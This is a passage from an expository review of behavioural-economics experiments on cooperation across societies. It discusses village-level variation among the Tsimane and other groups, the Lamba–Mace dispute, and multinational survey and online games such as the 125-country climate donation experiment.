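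It is therefore unknown whether contributions would fall among foragers, herders or horticulturalists. The Machiguenga gave only 22 percent in their single round, so their contributions could not have fallen far. The Aché and the Orma gave around 60 percent, and their contributions could have fallen steeply, as in Melbourne, fallen gradually, as in Honduras, or followed neither pattern.

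## Differences between villages and between groups within one country

Most comparisons between societies use one village or one university to represent a whole people. Henrich ran the public goods game in a single Machiguenga community, and the sixteen-city experiment had one university in every country except Switzerland. If another Machiguenga village would have given 20 percentage points more, a gap of 20 points between the Machiguenga and American students is weak evidence of a difference between their cultures. We can attribute a gap to culture only if we know it is larger than the gaps between samples from the same culture.

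### Five Tsimane villages

The Tsimane results described earlier came from five villages of 40 to 70 people each. Gurven (2004), in *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*, lists the villages separately.

| Village | Distance from market town | Public goods players | Mean contribution | Mean ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachuela | Far | 20 | 27% | 41% |
| La Pampita | Near | 34 | 51% | 29% |
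| Catumare | Far | 18 | 60% | 37% |
| Ocuña | Far | 31 | 61% | 39% |
| Puerto Mendez | Near | 31 | 63% | 42% |

Contributions differed by up to 36 percentage points among the five Tsimane villages, almost as much as the 43 points between the lowest and highest of the five societies in the field project. An anthropologist who visited only Cachuela would have concluded that the Tsimane play much like the Machiguenga, who gave 22 percent, and one who visited only Puerto Mendez would have compared them with the Aché, who gave 65 percent.

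Most of this variation comes from Cachuela, the village that split up two years later. The means and standard deviations Gurven reports imply that differences between villages make up about 28 percent of the total variation in contributions. Without Cachuela, the figure falls to about 6 percent. The other four villages were therefore fairly similar, but a researcher who samples only one village can't tell whether it is typical.

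Cachuela made the second-highest ultimatum offers of the five villages, but it gave a little over half as much to the public good as La Pampita, which made the lowest offers.

The two villages near the market town averaged slightly more than the distant ones (57 percent against 52), but this difference also depends on Cachuela. Without it, the distant villages would have averaged about 61 percent.

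People whose households held more bought food gave less to the public good (a standardised coefficient of −0.40). When Gurven compared people within the same village, the coefficient shrank to −0.15 and was no longer significant. The association therefore seems to come mainly from differences between villages. With only five villages, almost anything that distinguishes Cachuela from the others will appear to predict contributions.

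### Nine more Tsimane villages

Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008, *Culture sometimes matters*) ran a dictator game in nine other Tsimane villages, with 20 to 25 givers in each, to find out whether such village differences were real. Average offers ranged from 28 percent in Jerusalem to 51 percent in Chacal. The average across the nine villages was 41 percent, compared with 32 percent in Gurven's earlier dictator game in one village. The dictator game measures giving to one person, so these results don't carry over directly to a public good.

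Of the 36 pairs of villages, 14 differed significantly at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about two. The village a person lived in explained 10 percent of the variation in offers. Age, sex, schooling, Spanish, sales of crops and need for money together explained 7 percent when village was left out.

The researchers also asked players what most givers in their village would offer. In six of the nine villages, the guesses matched the offers in their own village better than the offers in most other villages, so people had some idea of how their neighbours would behave. Views on the right amount to give differed even more between villages, from 21 percent in Tacuaral, where only 13 people were asked, to 63 percent in Chacal.

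Opinions about fairness didn't always match behaviour. In La Cruz, people thought 33 percent was the fair amount to give, but they gave 50 percent. Gurven and colleagues conclude that the villages probably differed in what people expected of one another at the time, rather than in lasting norms of fairness. If so, the same village might give a different amount a few years later.

### The dispute over the Pahari Korwa

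In 2011 the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace used differences between villages to challenge cross-cultural research on cooperation. They studied 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a small-scale society in central India. Villagers played a public goods game with money and also decided how much salt to take from a common supply. Differences between villages accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in money contributions.

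Lamba and Mace considered this comparable to the 12 percent of variation in ultimatum offers that lay between the fifteen societies in the earlier field project. They argued that because the Pahari Korwa share a culture, the villages must have differed for other reasons, such as their size and their residents' ages and family ties. The same factors could then explain differences between societies, because most earlier researchers had not separated a society's culture from the circumstances of the place they visited.

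Many of the fieldworkers from the original project replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2012). They objected that 12 percent is three times 4 percent, and that they had sampled several communities in 8 of the 15 societies in the first phase of their project and in 11 of the 16 in the second. They also divided the variation in the second phase into variation between sites, each usually one ethnic group, and variation between communities within a site.

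| Measure | Between sites | Between communities within a site |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game offers | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum game offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Offers in a dictator game with a punishing third party | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer the third party left unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% |

These figures are good evidence against Lamba and Mace's argument for bargaining games, where sites differed from two to more than ten times as much as communities within them. But the table has no public goods game, because the team did not run one in the second phase.

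In a longer online version of the letter, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add that public goods contributions and ultimatum offers should not be compared at all. They report that among the Tsimane, 27 percent of the variation in public goods contributions lay between villages, against 13 percent for ultimatum offers. This is a fair objection to comparing 4 percent in one game with 12 percent in another. But it also weakens the case for comparing societies by single villages, since Tsimane villages differed more in the public goods game than fifteen societies did in the ultimatum game. The 27 percent is less worrying than it looks, however, because it reflects the influence of Cachuela.

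These percentages affect how large a gap between two societies must be to be statistically significant. For a rough calculation, suppose that individual contributions have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, slightly more than among the Tsimane, and that a researcher recruits 20 people from one village in each society. If villages within a society did not differ, a gap of about 15 points would be significant. The gap must reach about 21 points if 4 percent of the variation lies between villages, and about 38 if 27 percent does. The Machiguenga gave 21 points less than the American students. Their low contributions could therefore be typical of the Machiguenga or particular to one village, and only games in more villages could show which.

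### What counts as culture

The two sides also disagreed about what a cultural explanation predicts. Lamba and Mace thought if cooperation varies with local conditions, people can't be following stable norms. Henrich and colleagues replied that norms can change with the environment. They expected people to follow a shared norm when a game reminds them of one, as the Orma did, and to be guided more by self-interest, kinship and circumstances when it doesn't. They also said it was unsurprising that people treat salt and money differently.

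This view of norms is more plausible than one in which everybody follows a fixed rule, but it is harder to refute because it can attribute differences between villages to local norms and similarities to a shared one. Henrich and colleagues do make one prediction that could fail. If norms have adapted to local conditions, those conditions should predict differences between groups but not between individuals in the same group. The Tsimane results on bought food fit this pattern, though five villages are too few for a serious test.

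The evidence for demographic explanations was not strong either. In the money game, behaviour varied with a player's age and with the number of guests they invited to a festival, which Lamba and Mace used as a measure of social networks. In the salt task, it varied with the number of adult sisters a person had and the size of the village. Henrich and colleagues point out that Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables and that none predicted behaviour in both tasks. Some of the links may therefore be due to chance.

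Lamba and Mace replied in a short letter whose title, *Behavioral variation needs to be quantified at multiple levels*, states their position. Neither side gave up its main claim. In *The empirical evidence that does not support cultural group selection models*, Lamba (2016) again presented her results as evidence against cultural group selection, the theory that cooperation spread because groups with more cooperative norms outcompeted others.

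Some evidence from Kenya supports the cultural explanation. Among 759 people from nine clans of Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herders, people were more willing to cooperate with members of another group when the two groups had similar norms and beliefs. A theory based only on a community's size and family structure doesn't obviously predict this.

Comparing different peoples who live in the same place also helps, since they share a climate and a local economy. Henrich and colleagues describe two such comparisons, both using the ultimatum game. In the Ecuadorian Amazon, John Patton found substantial differences between two ethnic groups living in one village. But in Papua New Guinea, David Tracer found no significant difference between the Au and the Gnau, who speak different languages and live in villages 1.5 kilometres apart.

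### Marriage customs in 36 Chinese villages

The public goods study that comes closest to separating differences between villages from differences between ethnic groups took place in southwestern China. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations*, recruited 20 people from each of 36 villages, 720 in total. Participants played once, in anonymous groups of four from the same village, with a return per token of 0.5.

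The villages differed in where people live after marriage. Among the Han, the Yi and some Pumi, a woman usually moves to her husband's village, and 57 percent of the women in these villages had been born elsewhere. Among the Mosuo, the Zhaba and other Pumi, neither partner moves. Men visit their wives or girlfriends at night, and children grow up in their mother's household. Only 9 percent of the women there came from another village. The Amdo and the Khampa fall in between.

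Theories of kinship make opposite predictions about villages where nobody moves away. Neighbours there are more closely related, which should encourage cooperation. But they also compete with their relatives for land and other resources, which could discourage it.

Villagers gave less where neither partner moves. The difference was 0.97 yuan (standard error 0.32) after Wu and colleagues accounted for sex, age, occupation, birthplace, relatives in the game and the share of men among the players. This is about a third of the standard deviation between individuals in the same village. Villagers in the Amdo and Khampa villages gave 0.43 yuan less than those in villages where women move, but the difference was not significant. People in villages where neither partner moves also gave less in a dictator game.

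Other differences were of similar size. Men gave 0.94 yuan more than women, and people with a job other than farming or herding gave 0.60 yuan more than those without one. Contributions were lower when more of the players were men, even though individual men gave more. A reported gap between two societies could therefore come partly from sampling different proportions of men and women, or of farmers and wage earners.

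Differences between villages accounted for 7.1 percent of the variation in public goods contributions. That figure includes differences between ethnic groups, which Wu and colleagues did not separate from village differences. Village and ethnic group together therefore accounted for little of the variation, although the villages included several peoples with very different family systems. After the researchers added their predictors, the village share fell to 3.4 percent. In the dictator game the village share was larger, at 16.4 percent before they added the predictors and 13.1 percent after.

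These results don't clearly favour either side in the dispute over the Pahari Korwa. A rule about where couples live is a custom, but it affects a demographic fact, the number of relatives a person has nearby. The rule also largely coincides with ethnic group, so the Mosuo and the Zhaba may give less for some other reason. Only the Pumi appear under both kinds of residence rule, and a larger comparison of Pumi villages would best separate the effect of marriage customs from that of other differences between groups.

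### Foragers who change camps

Villagers usually stay where they are, so it is hard to tell whether a village makes people cooperative or cooperative people happen to live there. The Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, offer a better test because they often move between camps. In a public goods game, contributions differed widely between Hadza camps but little within them, and people tended to have social ties with those who gave the same amount.

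Cooperative people might live together because they seek each other out, or because people adapt to those around them. In *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change and Mixing*, Smith, Larroucau and colleagues (2018) compared these explanations using games from four different years. They had data on 383 Hadza in 56 camps, including 137 people who played in more than one year. They found little evidence that individuals kept to the same level of giving, or that people who gave similar amounts later chose to live together. The best predictor of what a person gave was the average contribution of their current campmates.

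That supports adaptation but doesn't prove that campmates influenced one another, because everyone in a camp shares the same recent history. A good hunt or a quarrel could change how all of them play. In either case, a figure for "the Hadza" depends on which camps the researcher visits and when, and the same people might give a different amount after moving to another camp.

Camps can differ even more when players know who will benefit. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports on a sharing game played in 18 camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines. Differences between camps accounted for 42.9 percent of the variation in play, and camps whose membership changed less shared more. Play also matched how people shared in daily life, unlike play in the anonymous games among the Tsimane. The researchers attribute this match to their design, in which players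 divided resources openly, as foragers normally do. The same design makes the results hard to compare with those of anonymous laboratory games.

### Changing who shares the fund

The same people can look cooperative or selfish depending on who else is in the group. Thomas, Næss and colleagues (2016), in *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment*, gave 30 reindeer herders in northern Norway vouchers for five litres of petrol. The herders first decided how many to put into a fund for all participants in their district. They then received five more vouchers and made the same decision for a fund shared only with members of their *siida*, the group they herd with in summer.

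The median contribution was zero litres to the district and three to the siida. Eighteen of the 30 herders gave nothing to the district, but only three gave nothing to their siida. A researcher who had run only one of the games would have called the herders either free riders or cooperative, depending on the game.

Loyalty to the siida may not explain the whole gap. Thomas and colleagues multiplied each fund by 1.5, so a litre returned more to each member of a small group than to each member of a large one. Contributions were also higher in smaller siidas. All the herders played the district game first, and the experimenters could not tell them exactly how many people would share either fund.

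In games played in three small towns in the Indian state of Rajasthan, contributions also depended on who was in the group. Until 1947, a colonial border separated Kekri, under British rule, from Sarwar, in a princely state. People in the two towns gave similar amounts when they played with others from their own town. When groups included people from both towns, players from Kekri gave more.

### Students and other adults

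Students may differ from other people in their country as much as one village differs from another. Henrich and colleagues note that ultimatum offers in Missouri were indistinguishable from those in Detroit, Los Angeles, Kansas City and Switzerland. They suggest that communities vary less in large-scale societies than in small-scale ones, but acknowledge that university samples might hide variation within large-scale societies.

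*Variation in cooperative behaviour within a single city* (Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill, 2011) reports a dictator game played with randomly chosen residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, England. People in the affluent neighbourhood gave close to half of the money on average, and those in the deprived one gave about a tenth. This gap of about 40 percentage points is wider than the range among the nine Tsimane villages. A university laboratory would probably recruit few people from the deprived neighbourhood.

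In direct comparisons, students usually behave more selfishly than other adults. Belot, Duch and Miller (2015), in *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, had both groups play the same games in an Oxford laboratory. Students gave less in the public goods game and the dictator game and behaved more selfishly in a trust game. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for demographic characteristics, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk. Both groups understood the rules about equally well, so confusion among the older participants is an unlikely explanation.

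Students who volunteer for experiments might also differ from those who don't. Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2013), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, checked this at the University of Zurich, where students can donate to charitable funds when they register. Those who took part in experiments were as generous as those who did not. But in a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it, students returned less than other residents of Zurich.

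If students generally give less than other adults, comparing American students with Machiguenga villagers probably understates how much Americans and the Machiguenga differ. Whether student samples rank countries correctly depends on how much the gap between students and other adults varies between countries, and nobody has measured that gap in most of the sixteen cities.

Students can respond to a change in the rules much as the rest of their population does, even if they give different amounts. In *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished*, Gächter and Herrmann (2011) tested 566 young and mature people in urban and rural Russia. The option to punish did not raise contributions, and players in all four groups often punished people who had contributed. Russian students had behaved the same way in the earlier one-shot games, so the failure of punishment to raise contributions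 in Russia does not seem to be limited to students.

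## Surveys and online experiments in many countries

Most of the experiments described so far recruited students or residents of particular villages. Random samples of adults are not limited to these groups, but a survey interviewer has only a few minutes with each person, often by phone, and can't explain payoffs at length or run ten rounds with a group. Researchers who want data from dozens of countries have therefore altered the public goods game, some so much that their results are hard to compare with those of the original game.

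### A climate donation in 125 countries

The largest of these experiments was part of the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, in 2021 and 2022. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 50,339 people in 125 countries, which contain 92 percent of the world's population aged 15 and over. Most national samples had 300 to 500 people. Interviewers phoned random numbers in most rich countries and visited random households in most poor ones.

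The researchers paired each person with an anonymous stranger from the same country. Each chose between taking 100 dollars and taking 70. If both took 70, the researchers would give 400 dollars to a charity that fights global warming. Outside the United States, they offered amounts with the same purchasing power.

People who care only about their own money take the 100 dollars whatever the stranger does, just as they would keep everything in a public goods game. But laboratory players who all contribute end up richer, while two survey respondents who cooperate have 140 dollars between them instead of 200, and almost all the benefit goes to other people. The survey choice is closer to a charitable donation that takes effect only if a stranger makes it too. Some people may refuse because they don't worry about the climate or don't trust the charity, even if they would contribute to a fund for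 their own group.

A lone cooperator also achieves nothing, whereas a token in a public goods game benefits the others even if nobody else contributes. Suppose a person values each donated dollar at *v* dollars in their own pocket and believes that the stranger will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating costs 30 dollars and produces an expected donation of 400 × *p*, so it is worthwhile if

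400 × *p* × *v* > 30

Someone who thinks the stranger has a 50 percent chance of cooperating should cooperate if they value a donated dollar at more than 15 cents. At a 25 percent chance, the threshold is 30 cents. Optimists should therefore cooperate more often even if they don't want to match what others do. This makes a link between expectations and choices weaker evidence of conditional cooperation here than in the ordinary game.

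Andre and colleagues had first tried letting people choose how much to give, but found in pre-tests that people in some countries had trouble understanding this version. They also kept costs down by paying very few people. They told respondents in 114 countries that they would pick one country at random and pay one in ten participants there. They drew Togo. Giving up 30 dollars therefore cost a respondent less than 3 cents in expectation, which may have made cooperation easier. In the other eleven countries, including Japan and Saudi Arabia, the choice was hypothetical.

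Worldwide, 69 percent of people cooperated. The rate ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to 91 or 92 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and it exceeded 50 percent in 121 of the 125 countries.

| Region | Countries | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 | 86% |
| Western Europe | 22 | 83% |
| North America | 2 | 81% |
| South America | 19 | 79% |
| Eastern Europe | 22 | 75% |
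| South and East Asia | 21 | 66% |
| North Africa and Middle East | 12 | 62% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 56% |

With about 420 people in a typical sample, a national rate has a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little. But the rates vary four times as much between countries as chance alone would produce. Western countries rank near the top, which they did not do in the sixteen-city game without punishment. However, South America nearly matches North America, and Taiwan is among the three highest, so the divide isn't simply between Western and other countries.

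### A cooperation rate is not a contribution share

The 69 percent is the share of people who cooperated in the survey, so it can't be compared directly with the 40 to 60 percent of their money that students typically contribute, on average, in the first round. Each cooperator in the survey gave up 30 of the 100 dollars on offer, so participants gave up only about 21 percent on average.

A yes-or-no question also records only whether someone would give up a particular amount. Suppose everyone in one country would give up as much as 40 dollars out of 100, while in another country 40 percent of people would give up everything and the rest nothing. The average is 40 dollars in both. If researchers ask people to give up 30 dollars, everyone in the first country agrees, but only 40 percent in the second do. If they ask for 50 dollars, nobody in the first country agrees, but 40 percent in the second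 still do. Which country ranks higher therefore depends on the amount the researchers chose.

This matters for comparisons between societies because the spread of contributions can differ greatly, as it did between the American students and the Tsimane. We can't convert one measure into the other without knowing the whole distribution of contributions in each country.

### What high-cooperation countries have in common

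People in richer countries cooperated more. The correlation between a country's cooperation rate and the logarithm of its GDP per head was 0.62. A cooperation rate 12 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with a GDP per head about 93 percent higher. The difference shrank to 21 percent when Andre and colleagues compared countries on the same continent and controlled for climate, malaria, geography and genetic diversity.

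They also related cooperation to many other national characteristics. Each coefficient below is the change in the cooperation rate, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that characteristic.

| National characteristic | Coefficient | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.65 | 87 |
| Historical prevalence of infectious diseases | −0.59 | 114 |
| Quality of government institutions | 0.55 | 123 |
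| Kinship tightness | −0.53 | 123 |
| Historical exposure to the Western church | 0.52 | 120 |
| Trust in other people | 0.43 | 101 |
| Condemnation of cheating on taxes, benefits and fares | 0.22 | 89 |
| Historical exposure to the Eastern church | 0.21 | 120 |

Kinship tightness measures how far a society traditionally organised life around the extended family, through customs such as cousin marriage and clans. According to one theory, people in tight kin networks cooperate with relatives and distrust outsiders. The Western church banned cousin marriage, which loosened these networks and made people more dependent on strangers. The Eastern church enforced a similar ban less strictly, which would explain its smaller coefficient. Good courts and honest officials could also encourage cooperation with strangers by making it less risky.

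Culturally closer countries, as measured by people's answers to questions about values and beliefs, also had more similar cooperation rates. Each additional standard deviation of cultural distance was associated with a 4.2 percentage point wider gap in cooperation, even after the researchers controlled for geographic distance.

Andre and colleagues acknowledge that none of these correlations shows what causes cooperation. They examined the characteristics in the table one at a time, but a country can have several of them at once. Sweden, for example, is rich and individualistic and has good institutions and loose kinship ties, so its high rate fits every explanation equally well. People who readily cooperate with strangers may also build better institutions and richer economies, and the researchers think influence in both directions is likely.

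Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so 125 countries are far fewer than 125 independent tests. Comparing countries only within continents cut the GDP coefficient from 0.66 to 0.28. Within countries, regions with more cooperation were also richer, but the link was much weaker. Regional GDP was only about 8 percent higher where the cooperation rate was one standard deviation higher.

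The design could produce part of the link with wealth. The 30 dollars had the same purchasing power everywhere but were a much larger share of income in poor countries. If poor people take the larger sum because they need it, cooperation will rise with GDP even if people everywhere care equally about others. Cooperators had incomes 25 percent higher than those of defectors in the same place, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that cooperative people do better in life. Henrich and Smith avoided the problem by matching stakes to local earnings, which a survey could also do.

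The researchers compared groups of migrants living in the same country to hold their present surroundings constant. Cooperation differed more between groups whose countries of origin had more distant ancestry, as measured by genes and language. The difference grew by 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of ancestral distance. This suggests that some influences on cooperation stay with people when they move. But migrants are not a random sample of their home populations, and the groups may still differ in income or reasons for migrating.

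### What people expect of others

In 2026 the same four researchers published another analysis, *Homo cooperans*, in *Science*, with 101,123 people from the same 125 countries. Both papers use the same survey, in which a random half of the respondents received a piece of information before making their decision (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026, replication instructions). The 2025 working paper covers one half of the sample and the article covers both, so their agreement on a global rate of 69 percent is not a replication. The working paper is mainly about why countries differ, and the article is about why individuals do.

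Respondents also guessed how many out of 100 others in their country would take the smaller sum. According to *Most people cooperate* (2026), the University of Bonn's press release on the article, the average guess was 47 percent, 22 points below the true figure. People were too pessimistic in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86.0 percent cooperated, but respondents expected only 47.6 percent to do so.

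People who have no idea and pick the middle could produce an average guess near 50 percent, which would look like pessimism wherever most people cooperate, but this can't fully explain the pattern. In the working paper's half of the sample, four countries had cooperation rates of 50 percent or less. If people guessed too low in 124 countries, they must have done so in at least three of these four. People aren't pessimistic in all such games, since the Mapuche farmers in the yes-or-no game were too optimistic.

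People were much more likely to cooperate if they expected more cooperation, were more altruistic or patient, or thought their compatriots should fight global warming. On average, men and women cooperated equally often, and age made no difference. Expectations mattered much more in Finland than in Egypt, so even a factor that predicts cooperation worldwide may predict it poorly in a given country.

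The researchers told a randomly chosen group that most people in the world see climate change as a serious problem. This raised both expected and actual cooperation, though the effect on actual cooperation was modest, according to *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), an announcement by SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt. Because the group was chosen at random, the experiment shows that the information increased cooperation. It is weaker evidence that people cooperated more because they expected others to, since the message could also have persuaded them that the cause was important.

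### Compatriots and strangers in 42 nations

A graded game allows a closer comparison with the laboratory. In December 2018, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play an online prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate. Each player had 10 units and could give any number to a partner, who received double. A player who gives *c*₁ and whose partner gives *c*₂ thus ends with

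10 − *c*₁ + 2 × *c*₂

In Romano and colleagues' game, every unit given costs the giver 1 and earns the partner 2, the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the sixteen-city game. Apart from the scale of the payoffs, it is a linear public goods game with two players and a return of two thirds to each player. It differs from the laboratory version because only one other person benefits, and a player who receives nothing knows the partner is responsible.

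Each participant made twelve decisions with twelve different partners, without learning the results in between, so the experiment measures starting levels of cooperation and can't show whether cooperation declines over time. Sometimes the partner came from the same nation, sometimes from another, and sometimes players weren't told the partner's nationality. The researchers defined national parochialism as giving more to a compatriot than to the other two kinds of partner. It was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and averaged about a fifth of a standard deviation. Differences between nations accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in this favouritism, and neither cultural distance nor the rule of law nor kinship predicted where it would be stronger.

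Levels of giving differed more, from an average of 34 percent of participants' units in Japan to 49 percent in Bolivia, with an overall average of 41 percent. As in the 125-country survey, nations that were more culturally distant from each other differed more in cooperation, and people gave more in individualistic nations and in those with less infectious disease in the past. But Romano and colleagues had planned to study favouritism, and they describe these tests of cooperation levels as exploratory.

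Western participants differed little from others in the national averages, as in the games without punishment in the sixteen cities. With each nation counted equally and Greece left out of the Western group, the twelve Western European and English-speaking nations gave 43.5 percent on average and the other thirty gave 40.9. The eight Latin American nations gave 44.2 percent, slightly more than the West, while nine in East and Southeast Asia gave 37.8.

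Most participants played for hypothetical money. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers randomly chose which participants to pay, and found no significant difference in cooperation between those who were paid and those who were not. This suggests that using hypothetical money did not distort the results in those three countries, although each unit was worth only two and a half minutes of the average local wage.

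In a 25-nation sharing experiment described in the University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026), people were more generous to foreigners from countries culturally similar to their own.

### Games with a threshold

In a linear public goods game, every token adds the same amount to the fund's payout. But many real projects, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished. Two recent online experiments used games in which contributions pay off only if the total reaches a target, so a selfish player may have good reason to contribute.

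Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,371 people, mostly from around the Mediterranean, for *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*. Participants played six rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each player received 10 units if the pair invested at least 12 in total, or 15 if the pair invested at least 16. Players also kept whatever they did not invest.

If a partner invests 8 units, a player who also invests 8 receives 15, for a gain of 7. A player who invests 4 gains 6, and one who invests nothing gains nothing. If the partner invests nothing, reaching either target alone costs more than it pays. A selfish player therefore does best to invest only when the partner does. High investment in this game may reflect confidence in the partner more than willingness to sacrifice.

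Average investment ranged from 57 percent in Japan to 67 percent in Türkiye. Egypt was almost level with Türkiye, and the United States averaged 61 percent. People invested more in societies where they thought others placed a high value on honour, meaning a person's worth in their own eyes and those of others. They also competed harder in a separate contest game. People who personally valued defending their family's reputation invested more, while those who valued self-promotion and retaliation invested less. The link between honour and cooperation is notable because researchers often study honour as a source of conflict, but Jin and colleagues had not predicted it.

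Participants in this game expected partners to invest 60 percent on average, only slightly below the true figure of 62. The 22-point gap in the climate experiment may therefore be largely due to the yes-or-no choice or the climate cause, and we shouldn't assume that people are equally wrong about other kinds of cooperation.

The other threshold experiment gave players a way to protect themselves without helping anyone else. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), 7,504 people played in groups of four for ten rounds. Two members of each group were "rich", with 120 units, and two were "poor", with 80. A player could buy private protection for 60 units, or the group could jointly buy public protection for 160. Players who had neither at the end lost their remaining units.

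| Outcome | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share the public cost equally | 80 | 40 | 240 |
| All buy private protection | 60 | 20 | 160 |
| Nobody has protection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone is better off sharing the public cost equally than buying private protection, but relying on the group is riskier for the poor. After paying 40 units towards the public target, a rich player has 80 left and can still afford private protection if the others don't pay, while a poor player has only 40 left, which is too little.

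Rich players bought private protection almost twice as often as poor ones and contributed a smaller share of their money to the public target. It made no difference whether they had become rich by luck or by doing well in an earlier task. Poor players often ended up with no protection. Inequality rose in every country, partly because private protection cost rich and poor players the same amount, which was a larger share of a poor player's money. If everyone buys it, the rich go from having one and a half times as much as the poor to three times as much.

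Groups in all the countries were more likely to reach the public target when members contributed early and responded to one another's contributions. This adds to the evidence that conditional cooperation also occurs outside the West. Private protection was more popular in countries whose cultures accept hierarchy, and public protection was more popular in those that value harmony, though these are again correlations between countries.

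Although the groups played ten rounds, the game can't show whether the usual decline in contributions appears everywhere. Contributions add up towards a target, so players have no reason to keep contributing once the group reaches it. Free riding is not a dominant strategy either, because a player who contributes nothing ends up with nothing unless the others reach the target.

### A standard game in six rich countries

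Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, came closest to running the ordinary laboratory game with national samples. They analysed online data from 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, sampled to match each population by age, gender and income. Participants played one round in groups of four, with 10 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. The return per unit contributed was therefore 0.4, as in the sixteen cities.

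Kovacs and colleagues were mainly interested in trust, and used the public goods game to measure conditional cooperation, not to compare average contributions between countries. Participants answered questions like those in the Zurich contribution tables. Overall, 82 percent tended to give more when others gave more, 15 percent did not respond to others, and 3 percent gave less. In Zurich, Fischbacher and Gächter had classified 55 percent of students as conditional cooperators. The difference doesn't show that students are less cooperative than other adults, because Kovacs and colleagues counted anyone whose answers rose at all with others' contributions, including people whom a stricter classification would put in another category.

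Some of these people may have misunderstood the payoffs, but the result makes it unlikely that only students cooperate conditionally, at least in rich countries.

Country of residence explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in how much people sent in a trust game. Kovacs and colleagues expect country to matter more in a more diverse set, since all six countries are wealthy and four are in Europe. The design shows that researchers can run a standard public goods game with thousands of ordinary adults, but they have not yet done so across the range of incomes and cultures in the 125-country survey.

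### One country, several rankings

These experiments differ in almost every feature that could affect how countries rank.

| Experiment | Players | Choice | Rounds | Who gains from cooperation | Range between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues | 2 | Yes or no | 1 | A climate charity, if both cooperate | 28–92% of people |
| Romano and colleagues | 2 | Graded | 12 separate decisions | The partner | 34–49% of endowment |
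| Jin and colleagues | 2 | Graded | 6, with new partners | Both players, above a threshold | 57–67% invested |
| Malthouse and colleagues | 4 | Graded, public or private | 10, with the same group | The whole group, above a threshold | Not comparable |
| Kovacs and colleagues | 4 | Graded | 1 | The whole group | Not comparable |

Egypt has the lowest cooperation rate of the 125 countries in the climate game, is almost exactly average among the 42 nations in the prisoner's dilemma, and ranks second among the 13 societies in Jin and colleagues' threshold game. Germans cooperated three times as often as Egyptians in the climate game but gave slightly less in the prisoner's dilemma (40 percent versus 41 percent). Japan is more consistent, with the lowest average in both online games.

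Andre and colleagues compared the cooperation rates in their survey with earlier results. A country one standard deviation higher in their survey was, on average, 0.26 standard deviations higher in Romano and colleagues' game, a weak but significant link. For the 13 countries shared with the sixteen-city experiment, the figure was 0.77, but with so few countries it was not statistically significant. It rose to 0.89 and became significant when they used only young, educated respondents, who most resemble students. Their rates had no relationship with country estimates from a 2022 meta-analysis of published experiments. The games seem to have something in common, but not enough to predict a country's rank in one from its rank in another with any confidence.

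### Who is missing from the samples

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in who took part. Online panels leave out people who have no internet access, can't read the questions or never sign up for surveys. These people can be most of the population in a poor country, though they may be a small minority in a rich one. Romano and colleagues recruited participants to represent each nation by age, gender and income, yet only 24 percent of the Pakistani participants were women. The Egyptian participants were 29 years old on average, and Egyptians of that age who answer online surveys may be very different from the adults Gallup interviewed at home.

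Gallup's samples are much broader, but they have gaps too. About 19 percent of World Poll respondents declined to take part in the cooperation experiment. If all of them had taken part and kept the larger sum, the global cooperation rate would have been about 56 percent instead of 69, and if all had cooperated, it would have been about 75. The researchers weighted the answers by age, education and similar traits, but this can't correct for a difference in willingness to cooperate between people who took part and similar people who declined.

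Interviewers also avoided dangerous or remote areas, which contain 23 percent of the population in Mali, 20 percent in Cameroon and 17 percent in Madagascar. In several countries they skipped the smallest settlements. In Bolivia they interviewed 408 people by mobile phone, in Spanish, and probably reached few or no Tsimane. A sample can represent a country well and still contain almost nobody from its small-scale societies, because foragers and herders are a tiny part of most national populations.

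## Pooling the published experiments

Researchers have run cooperation experiments since the 1950s, most of them in a single country. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, so researchers can compare countries without running new experiments. The largest meta-analysis on this question found almost no difference between societies, which seems to contradict the survey in 125 countries.

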